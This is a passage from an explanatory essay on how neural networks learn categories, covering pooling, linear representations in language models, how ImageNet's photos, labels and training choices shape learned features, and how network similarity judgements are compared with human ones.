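The last layer usually computes one weighted sum for each category, and the network picks the category with the highest sum. Weighted sums can only separate categories with flat boundaries, so the network needs earlier layers to handle categories that a flat boundary can't separate. One example is the category "contains a step from dark to bright" for rows of three pixels, where 0 is dark and 9 is bright. The rows 0 9 0 and 9 0 9 belong to it, while 0 0 0 and 9 9 9 do not. Adding the two members pixel by pixel gives 9 9 9, and so does adding the two non-members. For any choice of weights, the two members' scores therefore have the same total as the two non-members' scores, so no cut-off can have both members above it and both non-members below it.

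Applying the filter and the threshold, then pooling over both results, gives 9 for each member and 0 for each non-member, so a cut-off of 4.5 separates them. A stack of filters alone could not have done this, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. In DiCarlo's comparison, the threshold and the pooling do the unfolding, and the last layer then makes a straight cut.

### Why this is more than subtraction

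A neural network starts from pixels, so it has to construct properties such as "has three sides" before it can keep or drop them. The classical account of abstraction, in which we delete properties from a list, doesn't cover this step because it starts with the list. Pooling does delete information about which of three neighbouring positions held the edge, and Buckner identifies pooling as the "leaving out" that earlier philosophers never explained.

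A network can separate an object's identity from its position without discarding either. Buckner cites a 2016 study by Hong and colleagues, who found that information about position and similar nuisance variables was easiest to read from the deepest layers of networks trained to recognize objects. Even in the seven-pixel example, the pooled output shows which half contains the edge.

This retained information helps in generating an example from a category. Networks that run similar steps in reverse have drawn chairs from new angles and chairs partway between two existing designs. Because pooling loses exact positions, these networks have to fill in plausible details, and crude versions of them leave a checkerboard pattern in the picture.

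This probably does not close Hume's gap. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a commentary on Buckner's later book, follows the philosopher Jerry Fodor in objecting that producing an image of a bell does not explain why the thought of a bell leads to the thought of food. The triangle case has the same problem. Hume's account requires the scalene triangle to come to mind exactly when someone makes a claim that it refutes, and the ability to draw any triangle does not explain why that one would come to mind. Buckner's answer to Locke is stronger than his answer to Hume, but it covers only moderately abstract categories, such as chairs or patterns of stones in the game of Go. Buckner leaves open whether such networks could discover number or logical validity without extra components.

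### Features learned by predicting text

Language models start from words rather than pixels, and their training task is to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The network turns the text so far, x, into a list of numbers c(x), and it has another list u(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for the prediction:

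P(y | x) is proportional to exp(c(x) · u(y))

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts both lists, and all the layers that compute c(x), to make the words that actually came next more probable. The word "she" is more likely to follow a sentence about a queen than one about a king, so a network that keeps track of this difference will predict better. Features form because they reduce the error, so nobody has to label any word as female.

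The formula also suggests why researchers often model a concept as a direction in the space of activity. Dividing the probability of "king" by that of "queen" and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = c(x) · (u(king) − u(queen))

The choice between the two words depends only on how far c(x) lies along the line from "queen" to "king". If the line from "woman" to "man" runs the same way, a single shift in c(x) favours both male words at once. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites an argument that next-word prediction, together with the preferences of the training procedure itself, pushes networks towards such an arrangement. On the simplest version of the idea, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) sets out, the network's state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present:

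h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

A network needs far more features than it has units. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarizes, the network represents them as overlapping directions. A single unit then contributes to many concepts and need not correspond to any one of them.

The evidence for directions is good but patchy. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of analogies of the king-and-queen type on an early test, but fewer than 30 per cent on a larger one. The mathematical proofs cover only the last layer, where the formula above applies. Some concepts have another shape. For example, certain models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Frequency in the training text also matters.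 In two models, researchers found a direction for the relation between a country and its capital, which often appear together in text, but none for the relation between a company and its chief executive.

The result can also depend on which concept the researcher looks for. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. When researchers trained probes to read from its activity whether a square held a black or a white stone, the probes were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When they trained probes to read whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99 per cent. The network did track the board, but it represented the stones relative to the player about to move rather than by colour. If the researchers had tested only for colour, they might have concluded that the network had no simple representation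 of the stones.

### What comes from the architecture and what from the data

Two design choices constrain a convolutional network before training. Its early filters cover only small neighbourhoods, and it uses the same filter everywhere. In the table, shifting the bar therefore shifts the filter's output by the same amount. This property is called translation equivariance, and pooling turns it into tolerance for shifts in position. Buckner notes that engineers describe such choices as infinitely strong prior assumptions, since no amount of data can overturn them. The choices also save computation. In one example he cites, detecting edges this way is roughly 60,000 times more efficient than connecting every input to every output. The network can also acquire tolerance for rotation by pooling over several different filters, but this depends on the training data, which determine the filters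 it learns.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have fewer built-in assumptions about images. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. A step called attention lets each patch draw on any other, near or far, in proportions that depend on their content. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) points out that standard versions have no built-in assumption that a shifted, rotated or mirrored object is still the same kind of object. They have to learn this from examples.

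Vision transformers need more training data than convolutional networks. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) reports that convolutional networks do better when images are scarce, and that transformers commonly overtake them when images are plentiful. The researchers who introduced the vision transformer concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive biases". *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes how a later team disputed the need for so much data by training a transformer with less. But that transformer learned partly from the outputs of a convolutional network, so it may have acquired some of that network's biases.

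Transformers also have inductive biases. Studies cited in *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that they tend to concentrate attention on a few items and favour functions that treat their inputs symmetrically. Mitchell's argument about the bowls of oatmeal would lead one to expect such biases.

We can sometimes calculate how far the data determine a concept. Hume asked how we distinguish the colour of a white marble globe from its shape when we never see one without the other. He answered that we compare it with a black globe and a white cube. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study nearly the same situation in neural networks, using red and blue squares and circles. They measure the cosine of the angle between the direction from red circle to red square and the direction from blue circle to blue square in the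 network's representations. A cosine of 1 means that the network represents shape in the same way for both colours, so a probe trained to read shape from red items will tend to work on blue ones too.

For a simplified network without thresholds, they derived the score at the end of training:

score = (1 − √(r₁r₂)) / (1 + √(r₁r₂))

Here r₁ describes the inputs and r₂ the desired outputs. Each is the strength of a mixed contrast (red squares and blue circles against the rest) divided by the strength of the plain contrast between squares and circles. If r₁ is 1 and r₂ is ¼, the score is only ⅓. If the desired outputs name shape and colour separately, r₂ is 0 and the score is 1, however entangled shape and colour are in the inputs. The formula is exact only under the model's assumptions. When Yang and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network on pictures of coloured shapes, the score did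 not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1. They also showed that with the threshold function from the seven-pixel example, the result depends more on the inputs and less on the desired outputs. The architecture therefore affects how much each part of the data counts, so the contributions of architecture and data cannot simply be added together.

### The charge of circularity

Edmund Husserl argued in the *Logical Investigations* that similarity alone cannot explain concepts. Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, applies the argument to convolutional networks. A red triangle is like a red square in one respect and like a green triangle in another. A system with the concept of red must be able to identify the respect in which the two red shapes are alike. If it has only similarities, it can identify that respect only through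 its similarity to earlier cases of similarity, and those only through still earlier ones. The regress stops only if something already determines the respect, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Lopes concludes that networks of this type have no true concepts, because logic requires exact sameness of meaning. "All cats are animals" and "Tom is a cat" imply that Tom is an animal only if "cat" means the same thing in both sentences, and a close resemblance is not enough. Lopes also draws on W. V. Quine to argue that these networks do not represent objects. A system that only registers similarity can respond to cat-like appearances, much as one responds to water or to redness, without distinguishing one cat seen twice from two cats that look alike. Lopes therefore thinks that the mind needs a separate symbolic system, with devices such as "the same", "all" and "some", which statistical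 learning can trigger but not replace.

The regress seems to me the weaker part of this argument. It is a problem for a mind that has to notice a similarity before it can form a category, but a trained network does not work in that order. The edge filter performs the same subtraction on every row, and that subtraction determines the respect in which two rows count as alike. Training sets a filter's weights by reducing errors, so the network does not need to identify that respect beforehand. Hume would also have rejected the premise that likeness always depends on an identical respect. He held that blue is more like green than like scarlet, although all three are simple and have no common ingredient. Lopes could still reply that a fixed response is not a meaning, since the number 9 does not refer to an edge just because edges produce it.

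The point about objects is harder to dismiss, because pooling can discard how many there are. The row 0 9 0 9 9 0 0 contains two bars, but after the filter, threshold and pooling it gives the same output, 9 0, as the row with one. That output indicates that there is an edge in the area, but not how many. Other filters could tell the two rows apart, so the example doesn't show that every network must lose this information.

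There is also evidence that networks can learn relations of sameness. In a hierarchical equality task, the learner sees two pairs of items and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching items or both contain mismatched ones. Some researchers had argued that such tasks require a symbolic architecture. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that learned to generalize on the task through ordinary training. The network's activity matched a simple symbolic procedure, but researchers had to re-describe that activity to find the match, because groups of individual units did not correspond to the procedure's steps. If that result extends to richer cases, the devices Lopes asks for might develop inside a network instead of beside it. However, recognizing one individual on two occasions requires more than judging that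 two items match.

Buckner defends only an account of how an individual system comes to represent categories. He sets aside concepts in the demanding sense, which involve agreement between people and objective standards of correctness, so much of the objection doesn't apply to his claim. Lopes's conclusion that convolutional networks lack concepts in the demanding sense is compatible with Buckner's account, and with networks having learned concepts in the weaker sense. But even if Buckner's account explains how a network came to put the fox with the starfish, we can't use it to judge whether the network was wrong to do so. For an image classifier, the people who wrote the labels usually set the standard of correctness.

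## Where people's categories enter a learning system

Human categories enter an image classifier at several stages. People take the photographs, choose the classes, label the images, set the training objective, and sometimes adjust the finished network to agree with human judgements. ImageNet's makers documented most of these steps, so a classifier trained on it is a good example to follow from data to use.

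### The photographs

ImageNet's pictures come from the photo-sharing site Flickr and from image search engines, so each shows something somebody thought worth photographing. At an event for the collection's tenth anniversary, someone asked Fei-Fei Li, one of its creators, why it used photographs. "We didn't really stop to think much about it," Li replied, adding that she supposed the team had wanted to represent the world as realistically as possible. Chávez Heras and Blanke (2020) object in *On machine vision and photographic imagination* that a photograph also records the photographer's choice of lens, distance and moment.

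Chávez Heras and Blanke studied photographers' choices of camera and lens in Visual Genome, a collection of about 108,000 Flickr photographs. They recovered the camera settings stored in the files of 68,085 pictures. Canon and Nikon made over 64 per cent of the cameras. About half of the pictures were taken at focal lengths between 35 and 85 millimetres, which the researchers regard as normal, and only 1.6 per cent with the longest telephoto lenses. They conclude that the typical photographer was a keen amateur with an interchangeable-lens camera. A network trained on such pictures learns how things look from the viewpoints hobby photographers choose.

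Photographers also like to fill the frame with one object. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the labelled object in ImageNet's average class takes up 35.8 per cent of the picture, compared with 24.1 per cent in an older collection. This framing habit affects even networks that train without labels.

### The classes and the labels

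ImageNet's class names come from WordNet, a catalogue of English words that puts synonyms into one entry and arranges the entries from general to specific. By August 2014 ImageNet had pictures for 21,841 entries. Researchers mostly use a subset of 1,000 that the organisers of a yearly competition put together. In 2010 the organisers picked entries at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach", because it is hard to say where a beach begins and ends in a picture. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. The list now has 120 dog breeds but no class "dog", because the organisers did not allow one class to contain another.

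The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the competition's classes "a rather skewed subset" of ImageNet. The skew affects which features are worth learning. The classes include 120 dog breeds but no chinchillas, so a network gains a lot from features that distinguish similar dogs and nothing from features that distinguish chinchillas from hamsters.

The organisers found pictures by searching for WordNet's synonyms for each class, sometimes with a broader word added, as in "whippet dog", and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to read a definition of the class and mark the pictures that contained such an object. At least ten people voted on each picture in a first sample, and the organisers used these votes to work out how much agreement the class required.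 For example, five people might have to check a picture of a possible Burmese cat, but far fewer would have to check one of a possible cat.

The workers were therefore confirming a category that someone else had proposed. A person asked whether a picture contains a bee is not prompted to answer "bee-fly". The organisers had a separate group check a sample of mammal and vehicle classes, and that group found 99.7 per cent of the labels correct. But this check would not reveal mistakes that both groups were prone to make. *Seeing the Unseen* (Jin, 2022) cites a later audit that found at least 6 per cent of ImageNet's labels wrong.

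Someone also has to decide how much each kind of error counts in training. As Freiesleben points out, one could penalize a network less for confusing a leopard with a cheetah than with an elephant, or treat all mistakes as equally bad. If all mistakes count the same, nothing in the training objective favors representing leopards as closer to cheetahs than to elephants, so any such closeness has to come from the pictures or the architecture.

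### Text

Systems that describe pictures in sentences also learn from text. About 33,000 Mechanical Turk workers wrote the descriptions in Visual Genome; 93 per cent of them were from the United States and 61 per cent were under 35. In 2018, a BBC team used a network trained on these descriptions to describe hundreds of hours of the BBC's archive for a television programme. The network described a statue of an Egyptian king as a woman holding a cell phone, presumably because people who describe Flickr photographs mention phones more often than pharaohs. It also produced many descriptions of men in shirts. "Man" is the most common object in Visual Genome, with twice as many instances as "woman", and "shirt" is among the ten most common.

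A language model learns from text alone, so people have already sorted everything it learns from into categories. Each word marks a distinction that speakers found useful, and the model can only answer in those words. Its internal features can still divide things differently. The Othello network, for example, learned from written moves but represented each stone as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

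### Which changes the network must ignore

Self-supervised learning does without labels, which might seem to remove human categories from training. One common version, contrastive learning, treats every photograph as a class of its own. The training program makes two altered copies of a photograph, for instance by cropping it in two places and shifting its colours. It then adjusts the network to give the two copies similar representations and to give other photographs different ones. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, set out the quantity that training increases:

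exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / [exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ)]

Here f(x) and f(x⁺) are the representations of the two copies, and f(x⁻) is the representation of another photograph. The dot product measures similarity, the sum runs over all the other photographs, and τ is a constant that controls how much differences in similarity affect the fraction. With only one other photograph and τ = 1, the fraction is 0.5 if the two similarities are equal, and about 0.88 if the similarity is 1 for the copy and −1 for the other photograph.

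No label appears in the formula, but x and x⁺ count as the same thing only because engineers decided which alterations to make. Each alteration trains the network to disregard something that another task might need:

| Alteration | What the network learns to disregard | A task that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping to between 20 and 100 per cent of the picture | How much of the object is visible, and which part | Telling a chair from the table next to it |
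| Mirroring left and right | Direction | Telling "b" from "d" |
| Shifting colours or removing them | Colour | Telling red cars from yellow ones |
| Blurring | Fine detail | Telling similar fabrics apart |

The example of the cars comes from *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which points out that networks trained to disregard colour can do badly when a task depends on it. Altering colour in training also affects how a network compares the fox, the starfish and the cat. If one copy of the fox is orange and the other is grey, the network has to match them by something other than colour, so being orange counts for less when it compares the fox with the starfish. When engineers choose what to alter, they settle in advance the respects in which things count as similar, as the weights do in the distance formula.

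ImageNet's labels often guide the choice of alterations. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes a study that compared alterations by how well the resulting networks performed on ImageNet. Cropping combined with colour changes produced networks that could compete with those trained on labels. The labels therefore help select the training method even when the network isn't trained on them. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) argues that such alterations encode rich knowledge about human vision, and that these methods could have been called "hyper-supervised".

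Purushwalkam and Gupta tested what networks learn from the alterations. They scored each network out of 100 for how steadily its units responded while an object changed in one respect. When part of the object was hidden, two contrastive networks scored about 84 and a network trained on labels scored 81, as one would expect, since cropping also hides parts of objects. When another object of the same category replaced the first, the contrastive networks scored 62 and 53, and the network trained on labels scored 66. Contrastive training treats photographs of two different chairs as separate classes, while training on labels puts both in the class "chair".

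Cropping also depends on how people frame their photographs. In a picture of a living room, one crop may show a chair and the other a table, and training then pushes the network to represent chairs and tables alike. This happens less with ImageNet, where most crops show part of the same object. To test this explanation, Purushwalkam and Gupta trained one network on 118,000 photographs of whole scenes and another on 118,000 single objects cut out of such scenes. On test pictures of single objects, the network trained on cut-outs scored 75.3 and the other 71.9. On full photographs, the network trained on whole scenes did better, scoring 64.4 against 59.6, perhaps because backgrounds and neighbouring objects help there. The differences are modest, but they suggest that what the method learns about objects depends partly on how people framed the pictures or outlined the objects.

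Researchers have tried to make fewer of these choices by hand. Purushwalkam and Gupta followed regions through videos, which gave them different views of the same thing, and the score for changes of viewpoint rose from 82 to 85. Other methods hide part of a picture and train the network to fill in the missing pixels, so nobody has to specify what it should ignore. *In-Context Symmetries* (2024) describes methods that train a network to register an alteration instead of ignoring it. Xiao and colleagues built a network with several representations, each sensitive to one alteration and unaffected by the others, and found that combining them worked best across their tasks. Such a network retains information about colour, but someone still has to decide whether the task requires it.

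It is not clear how much the engineers' choices contribute. Bouchacourt and Ibrahim (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, found that networks learn what to ignore mainly from the training data, and that alterations only added to this. That would make the photographs, which people also selected, a larger influence than the engineers' alterations. *Feature Dropout* (2022) questions whether engineers want networks to ignore features such as colour completely. Engineers could turn every picture grey, but they don't, because colour is useful for tasks such as identifying birds. The alterations may therefore weaken a feature without removing it.

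### Tuning on human judgements

People can also shape a network after its main training. For example, developers tune chat models on people's preferences between answers, and researchers have tuned vision models on people's judgements of similarity. An early large experiment of this kind used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as deer, horse and truck. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues had 2,571 people sort the 10,000 test pictures, which produced 511,400 answers, or about 51 per picture. They trained networks on the whole spread of answers for each picture instead of one label.

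Suppose that 70 per cent of people call a blurry animal a deer and 30 per cent call it a horse. The training penalty, known as cross-entropy, is

penalty = −Σ (share of people who chose the class) × log(probability the network gives it)

A network that gives 99 per cent to deer and 1 per cent to horse has a penalty of 1.39, while one that matches the people's answers has a penalty of 0.61. If the only label is "deer", the penalties are 0.01 and 0.36, so the confident network does better. The choice of target therefore decides which network training favours.

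Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of convolutional network on each kind of target. With the human spread, average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent. On a set of less similar pictures from ImageNet, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent, and the penalty for wrong or hesitant answers fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The correct answers for the ImageNet pictures also depended on human judgments of resemblance, since the researchers counted "deer" as correct for an ibex, a wild goat.

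In a further experiment, they trained the networks on 50,000 ordinary labels and then tuned them. For one network, the mismatch with people's answers to new pictures was 0.54 after tuning on single labels, 0.42 after tuning on the average spread of people's answers for each class, and 0.34 after tuning on the spread for each picture. But the mismatch with the single correct labels was about the same whether the network was tuned on people's answers (0.21) or on single labels (0.20). Tuning on people's answers had made the network more like people but no better at naming the object. The human-tuned networks also resisted small, deliberate changes to pictures somewhat better, but a stronger attack reduced their accuracy to 1 per cent, compared with 0 for the others.

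Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the purpose. *To See Like a Human* (Beck, 2021) reports that the team wanted a machine that makes human mistakes because they could use it to learn how people see. For that purpose, people's answers are the right standard. Peterson also argues more generally that a perfect model should be confused "because the world is confusing, intrinsically". That seems doubtful for the deer, since the confusion comes from a picture only 32 pixels wide, not from any ambiguity in the animal itself. But a network given only the picture should still be unsure, and people's answers are one estimate of how unsure it should be.

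Later work has looked for the source of the gains. Asking many people can change the most common label as well as reveal a spread, and Peterson's team had not separated these effects. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, did so with two sets of digits. One set was handwritten. A network had produced the other by blending pairs of digits, and a second network had labelled the blends. About six people judged each picture, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most capable of three small networks:

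| Test pictures | Gain from people's most common label | Further gain from their spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, people agree | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Handwritten, people disagree | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Blended, people agree | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Blended, people disagree | +4.4 | +4.4 |

The spread of people's answers helped in every case, but for blended digits that people agreed on, most of the gain came from replacing the machine's label with theirs. People chose a different label from the machine's for about a third of the blends. On the disputed blends, a network trained on the machine's labels scored 88 per cent by those labels and 56 per cent by people's. Neither figure is obviously the true one, because a blend of two digits isn't really either digit. Pavlovic and colleagues think the main benefit of human answers is better-judged confidence, but they measured this by closeness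 to people's answers, which those networks were also trained on.

Label smoothing may provide part of the benefit of collecting human answers at a lower cost. It moves a little probability from the correct class to the others, without asking anyone. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not systematically compared human answers with different amounts of smoothing, so the case for collecting those answers was incomplete.

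*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) goes beyond claims about performance to argue that where the data are genuinely uncertain, the spread of human answers is the correct target. This is plausible for politeness, one of its examples, because whether a remark is polite depends largely on how people take it. It is much less plausible for a blurry image of a deer, because the animal is a deer regardless of how people label it.

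### From the same task to the same concepts

A network trained on a lot of human material may still not learn human concepts. A classifier is rewarded for predicting labels, and any feature that predicts them equally well earns the same reward. Freiesleben reconstructs the argument that infers shared concepts from shared tasks, which often comes with the claim that parts of the network, such as single units, store these concepts. Freiesleben accepts that networks perform well, but the inference also assumes that there is only one way to do the task, and training does not guarantee that.

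Freiesleben's sweaters and shoes can illustrate this. Suppose that every sweater in the training pictures is knitted and lies on a bed, and that every shoe is leather, has laces and stands on a floor. Four networks, each relying on a different feature, then meet a knitted lace-up shoe on a bed:

| Feature the network relies on | Accuracy on the training pictures | Answer for the knitted shoe |
|---|---|---|
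| Overall shape | 100 per cent | Shoe |
| Laces | 100 per cent | Shoe |
| Knitted texture | 100 per cent | Sweater |
| Background | 100 per cent | Sweater |

People supplied the photographs, labels and task for all four networks. Chávez Heras and Blanke faced the same uncertainty when they trained a network to tell wide-angle from telephoto photographs. It was right 83 per cent of the time, but they could not say what it had learned. They suspected it used the texture of blurred backgrounds, which comes from the lens, or warmer greens, which may only reflect that people often use long lenses outdoors. People can differ in this way too. Jin cites an experiment in which American workers imagined sports balls as orange or brown and Indian workers imagined them as red, probably because different sports are popular in the two countries.

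A defender of the argument can reply that real tasks are much more varied than this example. If enough of the pictures show shoes on beds, the background stops being useful, and perhaps only the human concept works in every case. Transfer learning offers some support, since engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks with good results. Freiesleben agrees that this rules out networks that learn only accidents of one data set. But a texture typical of sweaters is not such an accident, because it can remain a reliable sign of a sweater across many data sets even if people don't go by it.

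Researchers also have direct evidence that networks use some human concepts. In one method, they collect pictures with and without a property, find the direction in the network's activity that separates the two sets, and check whether moving along it changes the predictions. Freiesleben cites a network that relied on the color red to recognize fire engines, and another that relied on the presence of a woman as a cue for aprons. Both properties are human concepts, but the presence of a woman is not what the label "apron" means. Because people have to supply examples of the property, the method cannot find concepts that people lack.

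The evidence for single units is weaker. In one well-known study, the regions that activated the best-matching units overlapped by at most 30 per cent with the regions people had marked, and the researchers counted any overlap above 4 per cent as a match. When they later removed such units, the network's performance on the relevant class fell by only about 8 per cent on average.

Other evidence suggests that networks' concepts don't completely match people's. Noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, which could not happen if it relied on exactly the features people use. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and speculates that if prediction is the only goal, most useful concepts are ones people don't use.

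The argument is much stronger as a claim about where the abstractions come from. People chose the photographs, classes, alterations and judgements, and each choice made some features more useful than others. Even a program that learns a game without human examples usually gets the rules from people. But these choices only narrow what a system learns and don't fully determine it. A network trained on a list of classes with 120 dog breeds has to learn to tell dogs apart, but it can use their ears, their coats or a feature nobody has noticed.

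Supplying the labels does not make people the standard for whether those labels are right. Pavlovic and colleagues describe someone who tries to write a 7 but produces a figure that most readers take for a 1. A network could answer "7", agreeing with the writer, or "1", agreeing with most readers. Both standards are human, and the picture's origin does not determine which should apply.

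## How learned categories are compared with human ones, and what the comparisons found

We can measure how often a network's answers match people's without deciding which answer is right for a figure that could be a 1 or a 7. But a network can give the same answers as people for different reasons. The network that relied on knitted texture, for example, gave the right answers until it was shown a knitted shoe. Several of the methods below try to construct cases like this, in which different reasons lead to different answers.

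### Odd-one-out judgments

To give a network the odd-one-out test, researchers feed it the three pictures one at a time and record its representation of each, usually from one of the last layers. Each representation is a list of numbers. The similarity of two pictures i and j is the dot product of their lists:

similarity = xᵢ · xⱼ

The two most similar pictures belong together, and the third is the odd one out. Suppose a network represents each picture by two numbers, one for how much it looks like a mammal and one for how orange it is. With invented values, the fox is (2, 2), the starfish (0, 3) and the cat (2, 0). The similarity of the fox and the starfish is 2 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6. For the fox and the cat it is 4, and for the starfish and the cat it is 0. The cat is therefore the odd one out, as it was for most of the vision models that Lampinen and Greff describe.

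A further formula shows how close the decision was:

P(i and j belong together) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / (sum of exp(similarity) over all three pairs)

This gives 88 per cent for the fox and the starfish and 12 per cent for the fox and the cat. If we halve every picture's orange value, the similarity of the fox and the starfish drops to 1.5, while the similarity of the fox and the cat stays at 4. The starfish becomes the odd one out, although the network's information about mammals hasn't changed.

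The largest study of this kind is *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). It started with THINGS, an existing collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and even an ideal model could match only about 67 per cent, because people disagree with each other. The seven vision models tested scored between 35 and 51 per cent.

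They then collected judgments from another 473 people, five for each set of three pictures. The pictures in a set came from one, two or three categories. The table gives the percentage of sets on which each system chose the same picture as most people. The column for people shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Pictures in the set | People | Seven vision models | The same models after tuning | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
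|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 61.9 | 35.5–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.3 |
| One category | 65.9 | 40.8–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 61.3 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2 | 70.4–93.7 | 93.1–94.2 | 89.9 |

A large classifier trained on ImageNet labels had the most uneven scores. Among untuned models, it scored best when two pictures shared a category (93.7 per cent) and worst when all three categories differed (35.5 per cent, barely better than guessing). This is to be expected when training counts all mistakes equally, because such training does not reward a classifier for placing lizards nearer to dogs than to lemons. In a smaller classifier of the same type, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits that resembled them in colour, texture or background.

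To tune the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues first took a strong model trained on pictures with captions and adjusted its similarities to fit the THINGS judgments. They used this "teacher" to produce ten million artificial judgments about ImageNet pictures, then trained the other models to reproduce them. Afterwards, every model agreed with the majority on sets of three different categories more often than individual people did. This doesn't make the models more human than people, because a person's choices include quirks and slips that largely cancel out in a majority. A system that predicts the typical answer can therefore match the majority more often than most individuals do.

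### What the odd-one-out scores leave open

A low score may reflect how the researchers calculated similarity from the network's representation. In the fox example, halving one number changed the answer. Muttenthaler and colleagues tried a learned version of this adjustment, which reweights and mixes the numbers in the representation without changing the network. For one model trained on captioned pictures, it raised agreement with people on sets of three different categories from 46.9 to 68.2 per cent. That model already had the information needed to group things as people do, but the plain dot product gave it too little weight. For the large ImageNet classifier, the same kind of adjustment only raised agreement from 35.5 to 41.8 per cent, so its difference from people seems to involve more than how the numbers are weighted and mixed.

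Human similarity judgments accounted for only part of the gains from tuning. As a control, the researchers trained the models to copy the teacher before it had been adjusted to the THINGS judgments. A medium-sized classifier rose from 36.1 to 56.2 per cent with the unadjusted teacher and to 67.7 per cent with the adjusted one. About 20 of the 32 points it gained therefore came from imitating a model that had learned from captions. Another model got worse when it copied the unadjusted teacher, so the control does not show that captions always help.

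People also took longer over some sets than others, so their response times could be compared with the models' indecision. On sets of three different categories, the two had almost no correlation before tuning (0.18 at most) and a correlation of about 0.5 afterward. This suggests that similar cases had become hard for both, but some resemblance was expected because the teacher had learned from estimates of people's uncertainty as well as from their choices.

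People often disagree with each other in these comparisons. Given lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle, they give different answers, according to Lampinen and Greff. For sets of three different categories, one person matched the majority of the others only 62 per cent of the time. The instructions allowed participants to go by meaning or by appearance, so a minority answer was not a mistake. A model that disagrees with the majority may therefore agree with a large minority of people.

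Human-like groupings were useful for some other purposes. When the models learned new classes from a single labelled picture of each, the tuned versions did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. But the paper warns that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable, since human judgments contain flaws and contradictions.

### Comparing whole sets of similarities

An odd-one-out choice records only which pair is most similar. Representational similarity analysis uses the similarities of all the pairs. Researchers list every pair of pictures, rank the pairs from most to least similar according to people, rank them again according to the network, and measure how well the two rankings agree. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

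ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs, and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The table applies the formula to invented similarities for three pictures, with ranks in brackets:

| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
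| Fox and cat | 8 (1) | 4 (2) | 5 (1) |
| Fox and starfish | 2 (2) | 6 (1) | 0 (3) |
| Starfish and cat | 1 (3) | 0 (3) | 1 (2) |

For each network, two pairs are one rank out of place, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / 24 = 0.5. But network B chooses the starfish as the odd one out, as people do, while network A chooses the cat. So networks with the same score can make different choices, and a network can share much of people's similarity structure yet choose differently from them.

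Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the method to pictures that people had arranged on a screen, with similar objects close together. In one collection, the correlation between people and the untuned models ranged from 0.04 to 0.49. After tuning, all seven models scored between 0.74 and 0.75. For ratings of pictures within a single category, tuning helped with animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture and vegetables. The researchers suspect that this is because THINGS contains more animals and cars. If so, the models learned more about how people compare particular subjects than about how people compare things in general.

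The size of the correlation depends on how well one can measure each side of the comparison. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) uses the method to compare networks with brain activity. In early visual areas, the correlations were 0.15 to 0.30 for macaques and 0.01 to 0.08 for people. The macaque data came from electrodes that record single neurons, while the human data came from brain scans, which are much noisier. The two species also saw different pictures. For both reasons, the gap doesn't mean that the networks see more like macaques than like people.

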